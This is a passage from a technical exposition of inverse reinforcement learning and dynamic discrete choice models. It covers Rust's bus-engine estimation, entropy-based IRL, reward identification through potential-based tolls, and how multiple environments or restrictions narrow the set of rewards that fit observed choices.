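Rust's estimator, the nested fixed point algorithm, searches for the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable. Rust first divided mileage into 90 intervals of 5,000 miles and estimated how buses move between them each month. A 1975 bus stays in the same interval with probability 0.39, moves up one with probability 0.60 and two with probability 0.01. The algorithm then repeats four steps.

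1. Guess the cost of a replacement and the rate at which running costs rise with mileage.
2. Solve the smoothed Bellman equation for that guess.
3. Compute the probability of replacement at each mileage, and from these the probability of the whole record of decisions.
4. Change the guess in the direction that makes the record more probable.

The second step takes work because each new guess requires solving a new planning problem. The simplest method is to put trial values into the right-hand side of the equation and use the result as the next trial values. Each round multiplies the error by $\beta$. With Rust's monthly $\beta$ of 0.9999, each extra decimal digit of accuracy would take about 23,000 rounds. Rust instead used Newton's method, which took two rounds and about a minute on an IBM PC.

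The main estimates use 8,156 monthly decisions about 104 buses, including only 60 replacements. For these estimates, Rust assumed that running costs, which include the expected cost of breakdowns and of lost goodwill among passengers, rise linearly with mileage. We can convert the estimates into dollars using Zurcher's figures for the cost of a replacement, which were $9,499 for the newer buses and $7,513 for the 1975 buses. Rust also estimated a myopic version of the model, with a discount factor of zero, in which Zurcher considers only the current month.

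| Buses | Discount factor | Replacement cost in shock units (standard error) | Rise in monthly running cost per 5,000 miles | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67 newer buses | 0.9999 | 11.73 (2.60) | $3.91 | −2,708.4 |
| 67 newer buses | 0 | 8.30 (1.04) | $126 | −2,710.7 |
| 37 buses from 1975 | 0.9999 | 10.08 (1.58) | $1.71 | −3,304.2 |
| 37 buses from 1975 | 0 | 7.64 (0.72) | $70 | −3,306.0 |

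If Zurcher looks ahead, a newer bus with 200,000 miles on its engine costs about $156 a month more to run than one with a new engine. The unseen shocks are much larger, with a standard deviation of about $1,040, so most of the variation in when he replaces engines comes from factors the model doesn't explain. If Zurcher is myopic, the same decisions imply an extra running cost of about $5,000 a month, because only a very large immediate saving could justify a new engine.

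The statistical case against myopia is weaker than the difference in dollars suggests. The test gives a p-value of 0.029 for the newer buses and 0.053 for the 1975 buses. Combining all 104 buses gives a much smaller p-value, but Rust's own tests reject treating the two groups as alike. *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?* (Ferrall, 2021) recoded the model and found two types of error in the original analysis. The errors matter little, since the paper's replication files reproduce all twelve of Rust's estimates with modest differences and nearly the same p-values.

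The larger weakness is the assumption that running costs are linear in mileage. When Rust let running costs depend on mileage in any way, the forward-looking and myopic models fitted exactly equally well. An observer can therefore tell the two models apart from the records only by assuming something about the shape of costs. The observer might still reject myopia because $5,000 a month is implausible, but only by using knowledge about buses that is not in the record of choices.

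### Reading action values off the choices

V. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way in 1993 to avoid solving the planning problem for every guess. Dividing one logit probability by another cancels the sum in the denominator, which leaves

$$\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(a'|s)}=Q(s,a)-Q(s,a').$$

An observer can estimate the probabilities on the left by counting choices. In the machine example, the owner replaces a worn machine 16.7% of the time, so the value of replacing minus the value of keeping must be $\log(0.167/0.833)$, or about −1.60. This difference includes the future consequences of both actions, and the observer can compute it without solving the owner's decision problem.

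Getting from these differences to rewards takes one more piece of information, such as the reward of one action in every state. Suppose the observer knows that replacing costs 3. Under logit choice, $V(s)=Q(s,a)-\log\pi(a|s)$ for every action. Applied to replacing a good machine, this gives

$$V(\text{good})=-3+0.9\,V(\text{good})-\log 0.0355,$$

so $V(\text{good})$ is 3.38. The same equation for a worn machine gives $V(\text{worn})=1.83$. With both values known, the equations for keeping a machine yield rewards of 1 and 0, which are the true ones.

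The shortcut makes the answer more sensitive to sampling error. If the observer had seen good machines replaced 4% of the time instead of 3.55%, the same arithmetic would have given rewards of 0.82 and −0.11. Rawat and Rust explain that this noise makes the two-step method less precise than the nested fixed point, and that Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira found a compromise in 2002. It uses the first estimate of the rewards to compute better choice probabilities, re-estimates the rewards from those probabilities, and repeats. If it converges, it gives the same answer as the nested fixed point using the same choices, usually with less computation.

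### The same equations from entropy

Machine-learning researchers arrived at logit choice in a different way. Abbeel and Ng had shown that a learner can match an expert's performance by matching the expert's expected feature totals, but many policies may match those totals. In 2010 Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the most random of these policies, reasoning that a model should not assume any regularity that the data don't require. They measured randomness by entropy, $H(\pi(s))=-\sum_a\pi(a|s)\log\pi(a|s)$, which is zero when the agent always takes the same action and largest when all actions are equally likely. Their method is called maximum causal entropy IRL because it counts only the randomness in the agent's choices, not in the environment.

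Maximising entropy subject to matching the totals introduces one multiplier for each feature, and these multipliers act as the weights in a reward function. The resulting policy is the one that an agent would choose if it received that reward plus a bonus equal to the entropy of its own choices. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that this agent and Rust's agent behave identically. In a single state, the entropy agent picks probabilities $q_a$ to maximise

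$$\sum_a q_aQ(s,a)+H(q).$$

Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to 1, makes $\log q_a$ equal to $Q(s,a)$ plus a constant, which is logit choice. Substituting these probabilities back into the expression gives a maximum of $\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$, the same function that came from averaging over Gumbel shocks. Both agents therefore satisfy the same smoothed Bellman equation. That equation has only one solution, so they have the same action values, policy and distribution of histories. The proof requires the shocks to have mean zero and a scale that matches the weight on entropy.

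Rawat and Rust show that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the weights that make the observed choices most probable are also the ones whose predicted behavior matches the expert's feature totals.

What differs is the explanation of the randomness, and no record of states and actions can show which explanation is right. Economists treat it as payoffs that the observer cannot see. In the entropy model, taken literally, the agent has a taste for randomising, and Rawat and Rust find it unclear why a person would care about that. Bayesian IRL, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, treats departures from the best action as mistakes. (Logit choice can also arise when an agent economises on costly information.)

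The explanation matters most for welfare. If the shocks are real payoffs, the machine's owner is already doing as well as possible and can expect a total of 3.38 when the machine is good. Bayesian IRL uses the ordinary Bellman equation instead of the smoothed one, so the same replacement rates imply slightly different rewards of 1.07 and 0.13 for running good and worn machines. Under Bayesian IRL, the owner of a good machine can expect only 0.89, but could have had 3.02 by never replacing. An adviser would therefore tell the owner to stop buying machines only under the second interpretation.

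### Evidence that the method can predict

The Mexican school subsidy mentioned earlier came from PROGRESA, which began in 1997 and paid poor rural families whose children attended school regularly. To evaluate the programme, the government randomly assigned 320 villages to it and 186 to a control group. *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* (Todd and Wolpin, 2003) forecast its effect using data on 1,362 households in the control villages and pre-payment data on 1,949 households in the programme villages.

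Schools charged no fees, so these families' choices could not directly show how attendance responds to its price. But children's wages varied, and a child at school gives up a wage. In the simplest version of the argument, a family sends a child to school if it values attendance at more than the wage. A subsidy of 1,000 pesos for attendance offsets that much of the lost wage, so it should have the same effect as a wage 1,000 pesos lower. In the full model, couples decide each year whether to have another child and whether each child aged 6 to 15 goes to school, works or stays at home.

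Todd and Wolpin report that the model's predictions closely matched the results of the experiment. This is better evidence than a good fit to the original data, because they had chosen the exact form of utility partly by how well it fitted those data. But Todd had earlier helped to estimate the programme's actual effects, so the forecast was not blind. They also had to assume that families treat a peso of subsidy like a peso of a child's wages. Orazio Attanasio and colleagues relaxed that assumption in a competing model, but doing so required data from families receiving the subsidy.

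In the 2014 review, Rust cites another success, by Robin Lumsdaine, James Stock and David Wise. They studied a large firm that offered older workers a temporary bonus to retire, and their structural models forecast the response much more accurately than reduced-form models did. In both cases the new policy changed a financial incentive that already existed in some form. These successful predictions of behaviour do not test whether the models measure welfare correctly.

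The largest test of IRL has been in recommending driving routes. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), Matt Barnes and colleagues at Google represented the world's road network as 200 million states and fitted rewards to 110 million trips from a two-week period. They checked the recommended routes against 10 million trips from other days in the same two weeks. The fastest route matched the driver's route exactly on 38.9% of trips. Adding hand-tuned penalties for things such as U-turns and unpaved roads raised this to 42.8%, and the IRL model reached 49.6%. The 16% improvement mentioned earlier is the relative gain over the hand-tuned version, and the 24% is the corresponding gain for mopeds and scooters in a smaller set of cities.

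The study also compared behavioural models in nine metropolitan areas. Methods that assume drivers always take the best route matched at most 48.5% of car trips, while methods that allow for random variation matched about 50% with the most detailed reward function. This supports treating route choice as probabilistic, although the gap is small.

Learned rewards can improve predictions without being preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that was never closed. The fitted model gave that stretch of road a large positive reward, which corrected for the map's error and improved the route, but drivers probably did not value the gate itself. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that some of the learned rewards will not reflect what travellers want. The trips also came from people using the app's navigation, so many may have been following its existing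 recommendations.

Google's map shows where each turn leads, but in many other problems the observer would have to estimate the transition probabilities, which is difficult when the state is, say, a medical history. Several estimators from 2025 and 2026 avoid this by working directly with the recorded steps from one state to the next. Rawat and Rust describe one by Karun Adusumilli and Dita Eckardt that uses a reinforcement learning technique to calculate the long-run terms in Hotz and Miller's method. Another, by Kang and colleagues, uses two neural networks and provably converges to the right answer if the networks are flexible enough to represent it. Lee and colleagues used the text of serialised fiction as the state, inferred what readers value in each chapter and simulated other ways of charging for access. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete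 Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) provides a way to compute valid confidence intervals without assuming a functional form for the reward or the transitions, though it takes the discount factor as known. All these methods still assume that the agent's beliefs are correct, because they use what followed each action in place of what the agent expected.

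## What optimality leaves undetermined, and which predictions survive

In the last section, an observer recovered the machine owner's rewards exactly from two replacement rates, but only because they already knew that replacing cost 3. Without that knowledge, the choices do not determine the rewards, even if the owner chooses optimally, has correct beliefs and receives shocks from a distribution that the observer knows. Rust stated the general result in 1994, and in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002), Magnac and Thesmar worked out exactly how much information is missing.

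### More unknowns than data

With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, there are $|S||A|$ unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so the policy gives the observer only $|A|-1$ free numbers per state, or $|S|(|A|-1)$ in total. This is one fewer than the number of rewards for each state. In the machine example, there are four rewards and only two replacement rates. (Rawat and Rust write in one passage of "more equations than unknowns", but there are more unknowns than equations.) If the observer does not know the discount factor, it is another unknown.

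Magnac and Thesmar prove that if the observer fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and the current and future payoffs of one reference action, exactly one set of rewards for the other actions fits the choices. If the observer fixes them differently, another set of rewards fits equally well, so the observer cannot tell from the choices which assumptions were right.

### The rewards that fit

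Suppose that an agent must pay a toll $h(s)$ in every period it spends in state $s$, and also receives, each period, the discounted toll it can expect to pay in the next one. Its reward becomes

$$r_h(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\,E[h(s')\mid s,a]-h(s).$$

At each step, the changed reward adds the discounted expected value of $h$ at the next state and subtracts $h$ at the current state. Each addition cancels the next subtraction on average, so over the whole future only the first subtraction, $-h(s_0)$, remains. The agent cannot change its starting state, so this term is the same for every policy and the best policy stays the same. Rawat and Rust trace this result to a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng and colleagues, who called such a change potential-based reward shaping. Because $h$ can be any function of the state, it has one free value per state, which is exactly the number of missing data points.

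Under logit choice, if $V$ and $Q$ solve the smoothed Bellman equation for $r$, then $V(s)-h(s)$ and $Q(s,a)-h(s)$ solve it for $r_h$. The toll lowers the value of every action in a state equally, and logit probabilities depend only on differences between action values, so the choice probabilities do not change. Conversely, if two rewards produce the same probabilities, their action values can differ only by a function of the state, and working back through the Bellman equation shows that the rewards differ by a toll of this kind. The formula therefore describes the whole identified set for a given discount factor.

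One member of the set needs no calculation. Choosing $h=V$ gives

$$r(s,a)+\beta\,E[V(s')\mid s,a]-V(s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)=\log\pi(a|s),$$

so the logarithm of the observed choice probabilities always fits as a reward. An agent with this reward gets a value of $\log\sum_a\pi(a|s)=\log 1=0$ in every state. It has no reason to prefer one future state to another, and it behaves in the same way whatever its discount factor.

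The choices don't identify the discount factor, because the log-probability reward fits them equally well with any discount factor from 0 up to 1. That explains why the myopic and forward-looking versions of Rust's bus model fitted equally well once running costs could take any shape. Optimality is also untestable here, because any set of positive choice probabilities is optimal for the reward given by their logarithms. Economists could test optimality on shoppers' purchases because they assumed that more is better, but this model places no comparable restriction on rewards.

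An agent that always takes the single best action reveals even less. Ng and Russell gave the condition for this case in 2000, for rewards that depend only on the state. Let $R$ list the rewards, let $P_\pi$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under the observed policy, and let $P_a$ be the matrix for an agent that always takes action $a$. The policy is optimal exactly when

$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\beta P_\pi)^{-1}R\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for every action } a,$$

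where $I$ is the identity matrix. The product $(I-\beta P_\pi)^{-1}R$ lists the value of each state under the policy, so the condition means that no departure from the policy leads, on average, to better states. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies it, as does any constant reward.

If rewards may also depend on the action, optimality constrains them even less. Suppose the owner always keeps good machines and always replaces worn ones. This is optimal whenever the reward is at most $0.1\,V_\pi(\text{good})$ for replacing a good machine and at most $0.1\,V_\pi(\text{worn})$ for keeping a worn one. The rewards for the two actions the owner does take can be any numbers, provided the other two are low enough. Logit choice turns these inequalities into equations, because the frequency of an action measures how much better or worse it is than the alternatives. Somewhat random behaviour is therefore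 more informative than perfectly consistent behaviour, but only to an observer who knows the distribution of the randomness.

Ng and Russell proposed choosing, from the rewards that satisfied their condition, the one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir later showed that this amounts to a prior belief that rewards are sparse, meaning mostly zero. The rule gives a single answer, but the reason for preferring it comes from the researcher rather than the agent's behaviour.

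### One record of choices, many forecasts

The machine shows how much this can matter. Suppose the observer has seen the owner replace good machines 10% of the time and worn ones 50% of the time, on so many occasions that sampling error is negligible. The choices follow the logit model with mean-zero shocks, and the discount factor is 0.9. If replacing pays 0 in both states, then

$$V(\text{good})=0.9\,V(\text{good})-\log 0.1=23.03,\qquad V(\text{worn})=0.9\times 23.03-\log 0.5=21.42,$$

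and the equations for keeping a machine give rewards of 2.92 for a good one and 1.45 for a worn one.

Suppose the manufacturer improves the machine so that a good one never wears out if kept. Both actions then lead to a good machine next period, so the choice depends only on their immediate rewards. The owner should replace a good machine with probability $1/(1+e^{2.92})$, or 5.1%.

But the observer had no evidence that replacing a worn machine pays 0. If it pays $c$ instead, rewards of $2.92-0.45c$ for keeping a good machine and $1.45+0.1c$ for keeping a worn one fit the original choices just as well but give quite different forecasts. The corresponding tolls are $h(\text{good})=0$ and $h(\text{worn})=-c$.

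| Discount factor | Replacing a worn machine pays | Keeping a good machine pays | Keeping a worn machine pays | Forecast replacement rate for good machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −1 | 3.37 | 1.35 | 3.3% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 2.92 | 1.45 | 5.1% |
| 0.9 | 5 | 0.67 | 1.95 | 34% |
| 0 | 0 | 2.20 | 0 | 10% |

All four rows imply replacement rates of exactly 10% and 50% in the original environment. With other values of $c$, the forecast could be anywhere between 0 and 100%.

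Magnac and Thesmar show that, once the discount factor and the shock distribution are known, an observer can recover the difference in value between certain plans from an agent's choices. In this example, with the reward for replacing a good machine set to 0, keeping a good machine now and replacing it next period is worth 2.92 more than replacing it in both periods. This difference is the reward for keeping the machine now plus 0.45 times the reward for replacing a worn one. The second reward is weighted by 0.45 because it comes a period later and the machine wears out only half the time. The observer can recover this sum but not the two rewards separately. While machines wear out as before, the owner always faces the rewards in the same combination, so how the observer divides the sum doesn't affect the forecast. When good machines stop wearing out, the second reward drops out of the plan,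 and the forecast depends on that division.

The log-probability reward also leads to a forecast of 10%. Its values are zero in every state whatever the transition probabilities, so it implies that no change in the environment would change behaviour. An observer who adopted it would have estimated a formally valid reward function but would still be treating the old rule as fixed, which is the mistake Lucas criticised.

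### Fixing the reward of one action

Researchers usually assume that they know the reward of one action, called the anchor, in every state, which supplies exactly the $|S|$ missing numbers. Van der Laan and colleagues show that knowing the average reward in each state also works, for instance by assuming that the rewards of all the actions there average zero. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, point out that any set of restrictions that is exactly enough to identify the rewards is equivalent to fixing the rewards of some anchor.

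In a one-off choice, an analyst can usually set the payoff of one option to zero without changing the predicted choice, because only differences between payoffs matter. In a sequential problem, this is a substantive assumption, because the payoff of an option in one state also affects the value of reaching that state. For example, setting the reward for replacing a worn machine to zero affects how bad it is to own a worn machine, and therefore how much the owner must have gained by keeping the machine until it wore out.

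Some anchors are easier to defend than others. In their study of serialised fiction, Lee and colleagues assumed that readers who give up on a story get zero reward from it from then on. This is plausible, but it requires that giving up feels the same after a dull chapter as after a cliffhanger. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumption is wrong, the model will still fit the observed choices perfectly, but the estimated rewards will be wrong.

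### Which predictions are immune

Multiple rewards are a problem only if they lead to different predictions about what the observer wants to know. Kalouptsidi and colleagues derive conditions under which the predictions are the same, assuming the discount factor and the shock distribution are known. The tolls illustrate their main results. As long as each advance payment still cancels the next toll, the tolls cannot affect behaviour, so the observer does not need to know them.

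Adding an amount fixed in advance to some of the rewards preserves this cancellation. If the owner receives an extra 1 for every replacement, the replacement rate rises to 19.9% for good machines and 64.9% for worn ones under every equivalent reward. Tuition grants and payments for scrapping old cars are changes of this kind. Equivalent rewards also give the same predictions when an action is removed and everything else stays the same. If a rule prevented the owner from replacing good machines, the owner would replace worn ones 47.6% of the time under every equivalent reward.

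These forecasts still depend on the discount factor. For an owner with a discount factor of 0, the extra payment would raise the replacement rates to 23.2% and 73.1%. The difference between the forecasts is modest in this case, but observing more choices of the same kind would not eliminate it.

Predictions generally do not survive a change in the transition probabilities, because the advance payments were calculated for the old probabilities and no longer match the tolls. Changing only some rewards by a percentage also breaks the cancellation, because it scales some of the payments and not others. Predictions of how often people would choose a new option generally do not survive either, unless the option's rewards and its effects on the state can be built from those of existing options in a particular way. Economists have also asked how one group would behave with another group's preferences,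 for instance when studying racial gaps in the labour market. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that if only some actions' rewards are replaced with the other group's, the answer is not identified without further restrictions.

They also prove that very few changes to rewards are safe whatever the transition probabilities. An analyst can add amounts stated in advance, multiply all rewards by a common factor, or add the same constant to every reward. Any other change of the broad linear kind they consider must be checked against the estimated transitions, and most would fail.

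A simulated firm illustrates the difference between a fixed subsidy and a percentage subsidy. Each period the firm decides whether to be active in a market. It pays an entry cost, pays a fixed cost while it stays, and receives a scrap value when it leaves. Kalouptsidi and colleagues gave the firm known costs, then estimated them from its behaviour twice, first assuming that the scrap value was zero and then assuming that the fixed cost was zero. Both assumptions are common in applied work because data on such costs are rare. The probabilities in the table are for a firm outside the market when demand is low.

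| | Truth | Scrap value assumed zero | Fixed cost assumed zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Probability of entry, no subsidy | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Probability of entry, subsidy of 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Probability of entry, subsidy of 10% | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |
| Gain in the firm's value, subsidy of 0.9 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
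| Gain in the firm's value, subsidy of 10% | 5.5 | −0.3 | 89.8 |

A subsidy of 0.9 is the same as a 10% subsidy here, because the true entry cost is 9. When the analyst specifies the subsidy as an amount, both estimated models predict its effect correctly, even though their entry costs are badly wrong. When the analyst specifies it as a percentage, one model turns it into a tax, because its entry cost is negative and taking 10% off a negative cost raises it. The other model overstates the benefit by a factor of sixteen.

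Rust's study of bus engines raises the same issue. It varied the cost of a new engine in the model to predict how many engines the company would want at each price. If replacement costs can vary with mileage, the company's choices identify its response to a rise of $1,000 per engine but not to a rise of 10%. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that a demand curve based on such percentage changes is then not identified. Rust could draw one because the model assumed that a replacement cost the same at any mileage.

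Predicting welfare takes more than predicting behaviour. If all rewards doubled, for example, every equivalent reward function would imply the same new choices. But the tolls would also double, so the agent's estimated gain would depend on which reward function was used. A fixed subsidy leaves the tolls unchanged, so both the behaviour and the welfare gain are identified.

The same cancellation lets an observer compare policies without finding the reward. A toll changes every policy's value by the same amount, so it drops out when we subtract one value from another. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that an observer can therefore use the log probabilities in place of the true reward to calculate how much better one policy is than another. If we start with a good machine, use the rewards of 2.92 and 1.45 from above and leave out the shocks, never replacing is worth 17.2 more than always replacing.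 Using the logarithms of the observed 10% and 50% rates gives the same difference.

The shortcut works only with the original transition probabilities and the agent's own discount factor. If good machines stop wearing out, the advantage of never replacing is 29.2 under the first set of rewards, 22.0 under the log probabilities, and 6.7 under the rewards with $c=5$. An adviser can therefore use the shortcut to compare ways of running the present machine, but not to estimate what a more durable machine would be worth.

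These results are more reassuring for some questions than for others. Researchers can often state a subsidy in money, but many of the changes that motivate structural models, such as a new technology or a less predictable market, alter the transitions. In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues conclude that the data alone give a single answer for only a narrow set of counterfactuals, and they compute ranges for others.

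### Does the method still have empirical content?

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Dynamic Treatment Effects*, a 2007 paper by James Heckman and Salvador Navarro, shows that linking choices to measurements of their outcomes helps to identify dynamic discrete choice models. For example, people's earnings after leaving school contain information about the payoff from leaving that the decision to leave does not. Heckman and Navarro thought that many economists had drawn too pessimistic a conclusion from the work of Rust and of Magnac and Thesmar. They summarized that conclusion in a passage that Rust quotes: if researchers can identify these models only through arbitrary assumptions, "The entire dynamic discrete choice project thus appears to be without empirical content".

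Rust replied in 2014 that the theorems are true but that structural estimation is still meaningful. Every model is a simplification, so a restriction on the form of the reward can be useful without being exactly right. Restrictions also make a model testable, whereas a theory that can fit any behaviour has no explanatory value. When several models fit about equally well, Rust recommends gathering more data, including from experiments, although even unlimited experiments might not single out one model.

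The defence works for restrictions that can be tested against the data. If a researcher assumes that running costs rise linearly and they actually rise steeply at high mileage, the model will fit badly and the researcher may notice. The value assigned to an anchor action can't be tested this way, because the model fits perfectly whatever value the researcher chooses. A bad choice can go undetected until someone brings in information other than the agent's choices.

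Kalouptsidi and colleagues did this for American farmland. Paul Scott had earlier used a model to infer the costs of switching fields in and out of crops from landowners' yearly choices. He had little evidence for fixing the anchor, so he assumed that leaving a field out of crops involved no switching costs or benefits, however long it had been out. Kalouptsidi and colleagues added data on field sale prices, treating each price as a measure of the field's value to its owner, and rejected Scott's assumption. The estimated average cost of replanting a field that had just been in crops was $722 an acre in Scott's version and $1,229 with the sale prices.

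The error had no effect on one important forecast. Both versions predict the same long-run response of land use to a lasting change in crop returns, a figure that matters for decisions about farm subsidies and biofuels. But their predictions differ, sometimes even in direction, for what would happen if replanting became more expensive, as it would under a tax on fertiliser. No further records of planting decisions could have settled which prediction is right, but sale prices can, provided that they measure what land is worth to its owners. Kalouptsidi and colleagues checked part of this assumption and found that the fields sold were broadly similar to other fields and that land use did not tend to change when fields were sold.

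## How more environments or restrictions on the reward narrow the set

Sale prices for farmland narrowed the set of possible rewards because they contain information that planting decisions do not. An observer who sees only the agent's choices can still narrow the set by watching the agent in a second environment or by restricting the form of the reward. Both approaches keep the assumption that the agent chooses optimally.

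### The machine's owner in a second environment

The owner replaced 10% of good machines and 50% of worn ones. If we set the reward for replacing a good machine to 0, those rates are consistent with any reward $c$ for replacing a worn one, provided that the reward for keeping a good machine is $2.92-0.45c$.

Now suppose the manufacturer really does improve the machine so that good ones never wear out, and the observer sees the same owner replace 5.1% of them. Only immediate rewards matter to that choice, so the log odds measure them directly:

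$$r(\text{good, keep})-r(\text{good, replace})=\log\frac{0.949}{0.051}\approx 2.92.$$

Therefore $2.92-0.45c=2.92$, so $c=0$. Replacing a worn machine gives the same reward as replacing a good one, and keeping a worn machine gives a reward of 1.45.

The new environment also provides a check. If the owner still has some worn machines, these rewards imply a replacement rate of 72% for them. A different observed rate would show that at least one assumption is false.

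One of those assumptions is the discount factor of 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.5, the same three rates would imply that the payoff from replacing a worn machine is 1.29 lower than from replacing a good one. Another is that the shocks have the same spread in both environments. If they were twice as spread out in the new one, a replacement rate of 5.1% would indicate a payoff difference of 5.84 in the original units, and $c$ would be −6.5. The observer also assumes that the owner's preferences stayed the same when the machine changed.

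An observer who is unsure of the discount factor could estimate it from the replacement rate for worn machines, since a discount factor of 0.5 implies a rate of 61% instead of 72%. But then no data would remain to check the other assumptions.

### The general result

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that this holds more generally. If two agents follow the logit model but have different discount factors or face different transition probabilities, and the two situations differ enough, their policies either determine a shared reward function up to a constant or show that no single reward function fits both.

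The proof starts from the fact that an agent's policy and values together determine its reward. For agent $i$, with policy $\pi_i$, values $V_i$ and discount factor $\beta_i$,

$$r(s,a)=\log\pi_i(a|s)+V_i(s)-\beta_iE_i[V_i(s')\mid s,a],$$

where $E_i$ averages over the next state in agent $i$'s environment. The left-hand side is the same for both agents, so subtracting one equation from the other eliminates the reward:

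$$\log\frac{\pi_1(a|s)}{\pi_2(a|s)}=\beta_1E_1[V_1(s')\mid s,a]-V_1(s)-\beta_2E_2[V_2(s')\mid s,a]+V_2(s).$$

There are $|S||A|$ linear equations, one for each state and action, and the observer knows everything in them except the $2|S|$ values. The equations cannot fully determine the values, because adding the same amount to every reward raises all the values without changing any choice. If nothing else is left undetermined, the values and the reward are known up to a constant.

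Cao and colleagues stated the requirement in a form that is hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned it into a calculation in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Let $P^i_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$. The reward is identified up to a constant if and only if the matrix formed by stacking the blocks $[\,I-\beta_1P^1_a,\;\; I-\beta_2P^2_a\,]$ for all the actions has rank $2|S|-1$. The rank is the number of independent equations. For the machine it is 3, and the observer has four replacement rates, so one rate was left over as a check.

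Choices made in the same environment can also narrow the set if the discount factors differ. A second owner with the same rewards but a discount factor of 0 would compare only immediate payoffs, and so would replace 5.1% of good machines and 19% of worn ones. Those rates determine $c$, just as the choices with the improved machine did. In practice, it would be hard to find two people who differ in patience but share all their other tastes.

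A deadline can provide similar variation in a single person. In the last month before a known closing date, even a patient owner has no future to consider, and a month earlier the owner has only one more month to consider. Kim and colleagues used this idea in 2021 for environments without chance, assuming that the reward stays the same as the deadline approaches. Cao and colleagues extended the method to environments with chance, where the observer must know what the agent gets at the end. The method also fails if the states form a strict cycle, such as two groups that the agent always visits alternately, because raising the rewards in one group and lowering those in the other by a suitable amount leaves every choice unchanged.

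Observing more agents does not always narrow the set of possible rewards. Suppose the owner's state includes the weather, which no action can affect. Adding 10 to every reward in rainy months does not change what the owner should do, however the weather behaves, so the observer can never learn whether the owner likes rain. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of agents is enough to identify the reward when the state includes such a variable. These variables are common in economics, where firms face demand and prices they cannot control.

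But the observer may not need the full reward. Rolland and colleagues show that if observing an agent in a new environment would narrow the set no further, any reward that fits the agents already observed will also produce the right behaviour there. They simulated agents moving on a grid while wind pushed them about. Once the observer had seen agents in four different wind patterns, further agents added no information. The true reward was still not identified, but the inferred one produced optimal behaviour under a new wind pattern. In a simulated investment problem, observing two firms with mildly volatile productivity was enough to predict a firm's behaviour when productivity was at least fifteen times as volatile. The simulations gave the observer the agents' exact policies, which real data never do.

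### Environments that differ too little

The rank condition either holds or fails, and it can hold for two environments that are almost the same. Suppose the manufacturer's improvement only reduces the chance of a good machine wearing out from 0.5 to 0.49. The condition still holds, so unlimited data would reveal $c$. The table compares this improvement with the larger one for two values of $c$ that fit the original data equally well.

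| Chance that a good machine wears out in the second environment | Replacing a worn machine pays ($c$) | Good machines replaced | Worn machines replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.1% | 72% |
| 0 | 5 | 34% | 0.8% |
| 0.49 | 0 | 9.9% | 50.3% |
| 0.49 | 5 | 10.2% | 49.3% |

A few dozen decisions would distinguish the two values with the larger improvement, but with the smaller one the observer would need roughly 10,000 decisions about worn machines just for the gap to reach two standard errors, assuming the original rates were known exactly.

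*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example of how badly this can turn out. An agent receives 1 in a good state and 0 in a bad one. In the first environment, its actions have no effect on where it goes next, so it picks them at random. In the second, the actions again have no effect, except that one action in the bad state makes the agent slightly more likely to stay there. The rank condition holds however slight that difference is, but a reward of −1 in the good state, the opposite of the true reward, fits the first agent perfectly and the second almost perfectly.

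The mistake becomes serious in a third environment, where the agent always moves from the bad state to the good one and can then stay or leave. It would stay 66% of the time with the true reward but only 36% with the reversed reward.

Each environment has its own set of tolls that leave behaviour unchanged, and the rank condition holds when the two sets share only constants. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace this condition with a measure of how different the environments are, based on the angles between the sets. When an angle is small, some toll that has no effect in one environment has almost no effect in the other, and ordinary sampling error can hide that small effect. If the angles are large enough and the agents are close to optimal under the recovered reward, that reward is guaranteed to work well under any transition probabilities. An observer who can choose the second environment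 should therefore make it very different from the first. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show that a reward learned from one agent can carry over to small changes in its environment.

### Restrictions that reveal the discount factor

An observer without a second environment can instead assume something about the reward. Economists have often tried to learn the discount factor this way, by looking for something that changes an agent's future payoffs but not its present ones. *Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2020) discusses a study of drivers who collect points when they buy petrol. Until a driver has enough points to claim a loyalty reward, the number of points presumably doesn't affect what a tank of petrol is worth today. But drivers bought petrol more often as they got closer to the loyalty reward. Drivers who cared nothing for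 the future would not do this, and the size of the increase indicates how much drivers discount the loyalty reward.

Abbring and Daljord call such an assumption an exclusion restriction. In its basic form, it requires two particular combinations of state and action to have the same reward. They also assume that the reward for one action is known, at least up to a constant. The restriction then yields an equation in which the discount factor is the only unknown.

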